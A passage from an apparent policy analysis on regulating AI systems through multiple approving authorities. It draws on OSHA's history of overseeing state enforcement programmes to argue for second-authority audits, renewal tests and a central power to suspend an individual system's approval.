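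The bank study suggests an audit that would measure differences in strictness directly, which counting inspections cannot do. A central body could send a random tenth of applications to a second authority without revealing the first authority's decision. This would add roughly a tenth to the assessment work.

Expiry dates make authorities re-examine software that may have changed, but their value depends on the test. If a system had to pass the 100-item test three times, the 6% system would succeed only 9% of the time, but the 4% system would succeed only 49% of the time. With 1,000 items, the figures would be about 0.1% and 86%. Renewals also create queues, as they did for European device manufacturers. There is no direct evidence yet on how expiry dates affect the safety of AI systems.

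A central body can step in faster when it has never fully given up its authority. In September 1991 a fire at a chicken plant in North Carolina killed 25 workers. The state had only initial approval, so OSHA resumed enforcement there the next month and kept a presence until 1995. Hawaii had final approval. OSHA wrote to its governor in September 2010 about the programme's poor performance, but they did not finalise an agreement to share enforcement until September 2012.

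Taking over a state's enforcement takes a lot of OSHA's resources. When California stopped enforcing safety rules in private workplaces in 1987, OSHA sent about a third of its inspectors and supervisors there, and some of its other work suffered, including its monitoring of other states. A full federal takeover also removes any state rules that are stricter than OSHA's and leaves state and local government workers without coverage. The threat of a takeover has probably become less credible since then, because OSHA has fewer inspectors to send. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) puts their number at 736 in June 2025, down from 846 some sixteen months earlier.

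In 2013 GAO suggested that Congress give OSHA a quicker way to step into states with final approval. A central AI regulator could avoid a similar delay by keeping the power to suspend a single system's approval, much as a Japanese police chief can halt one driverless service. It would also need enough of its own testers to know when to use that power.
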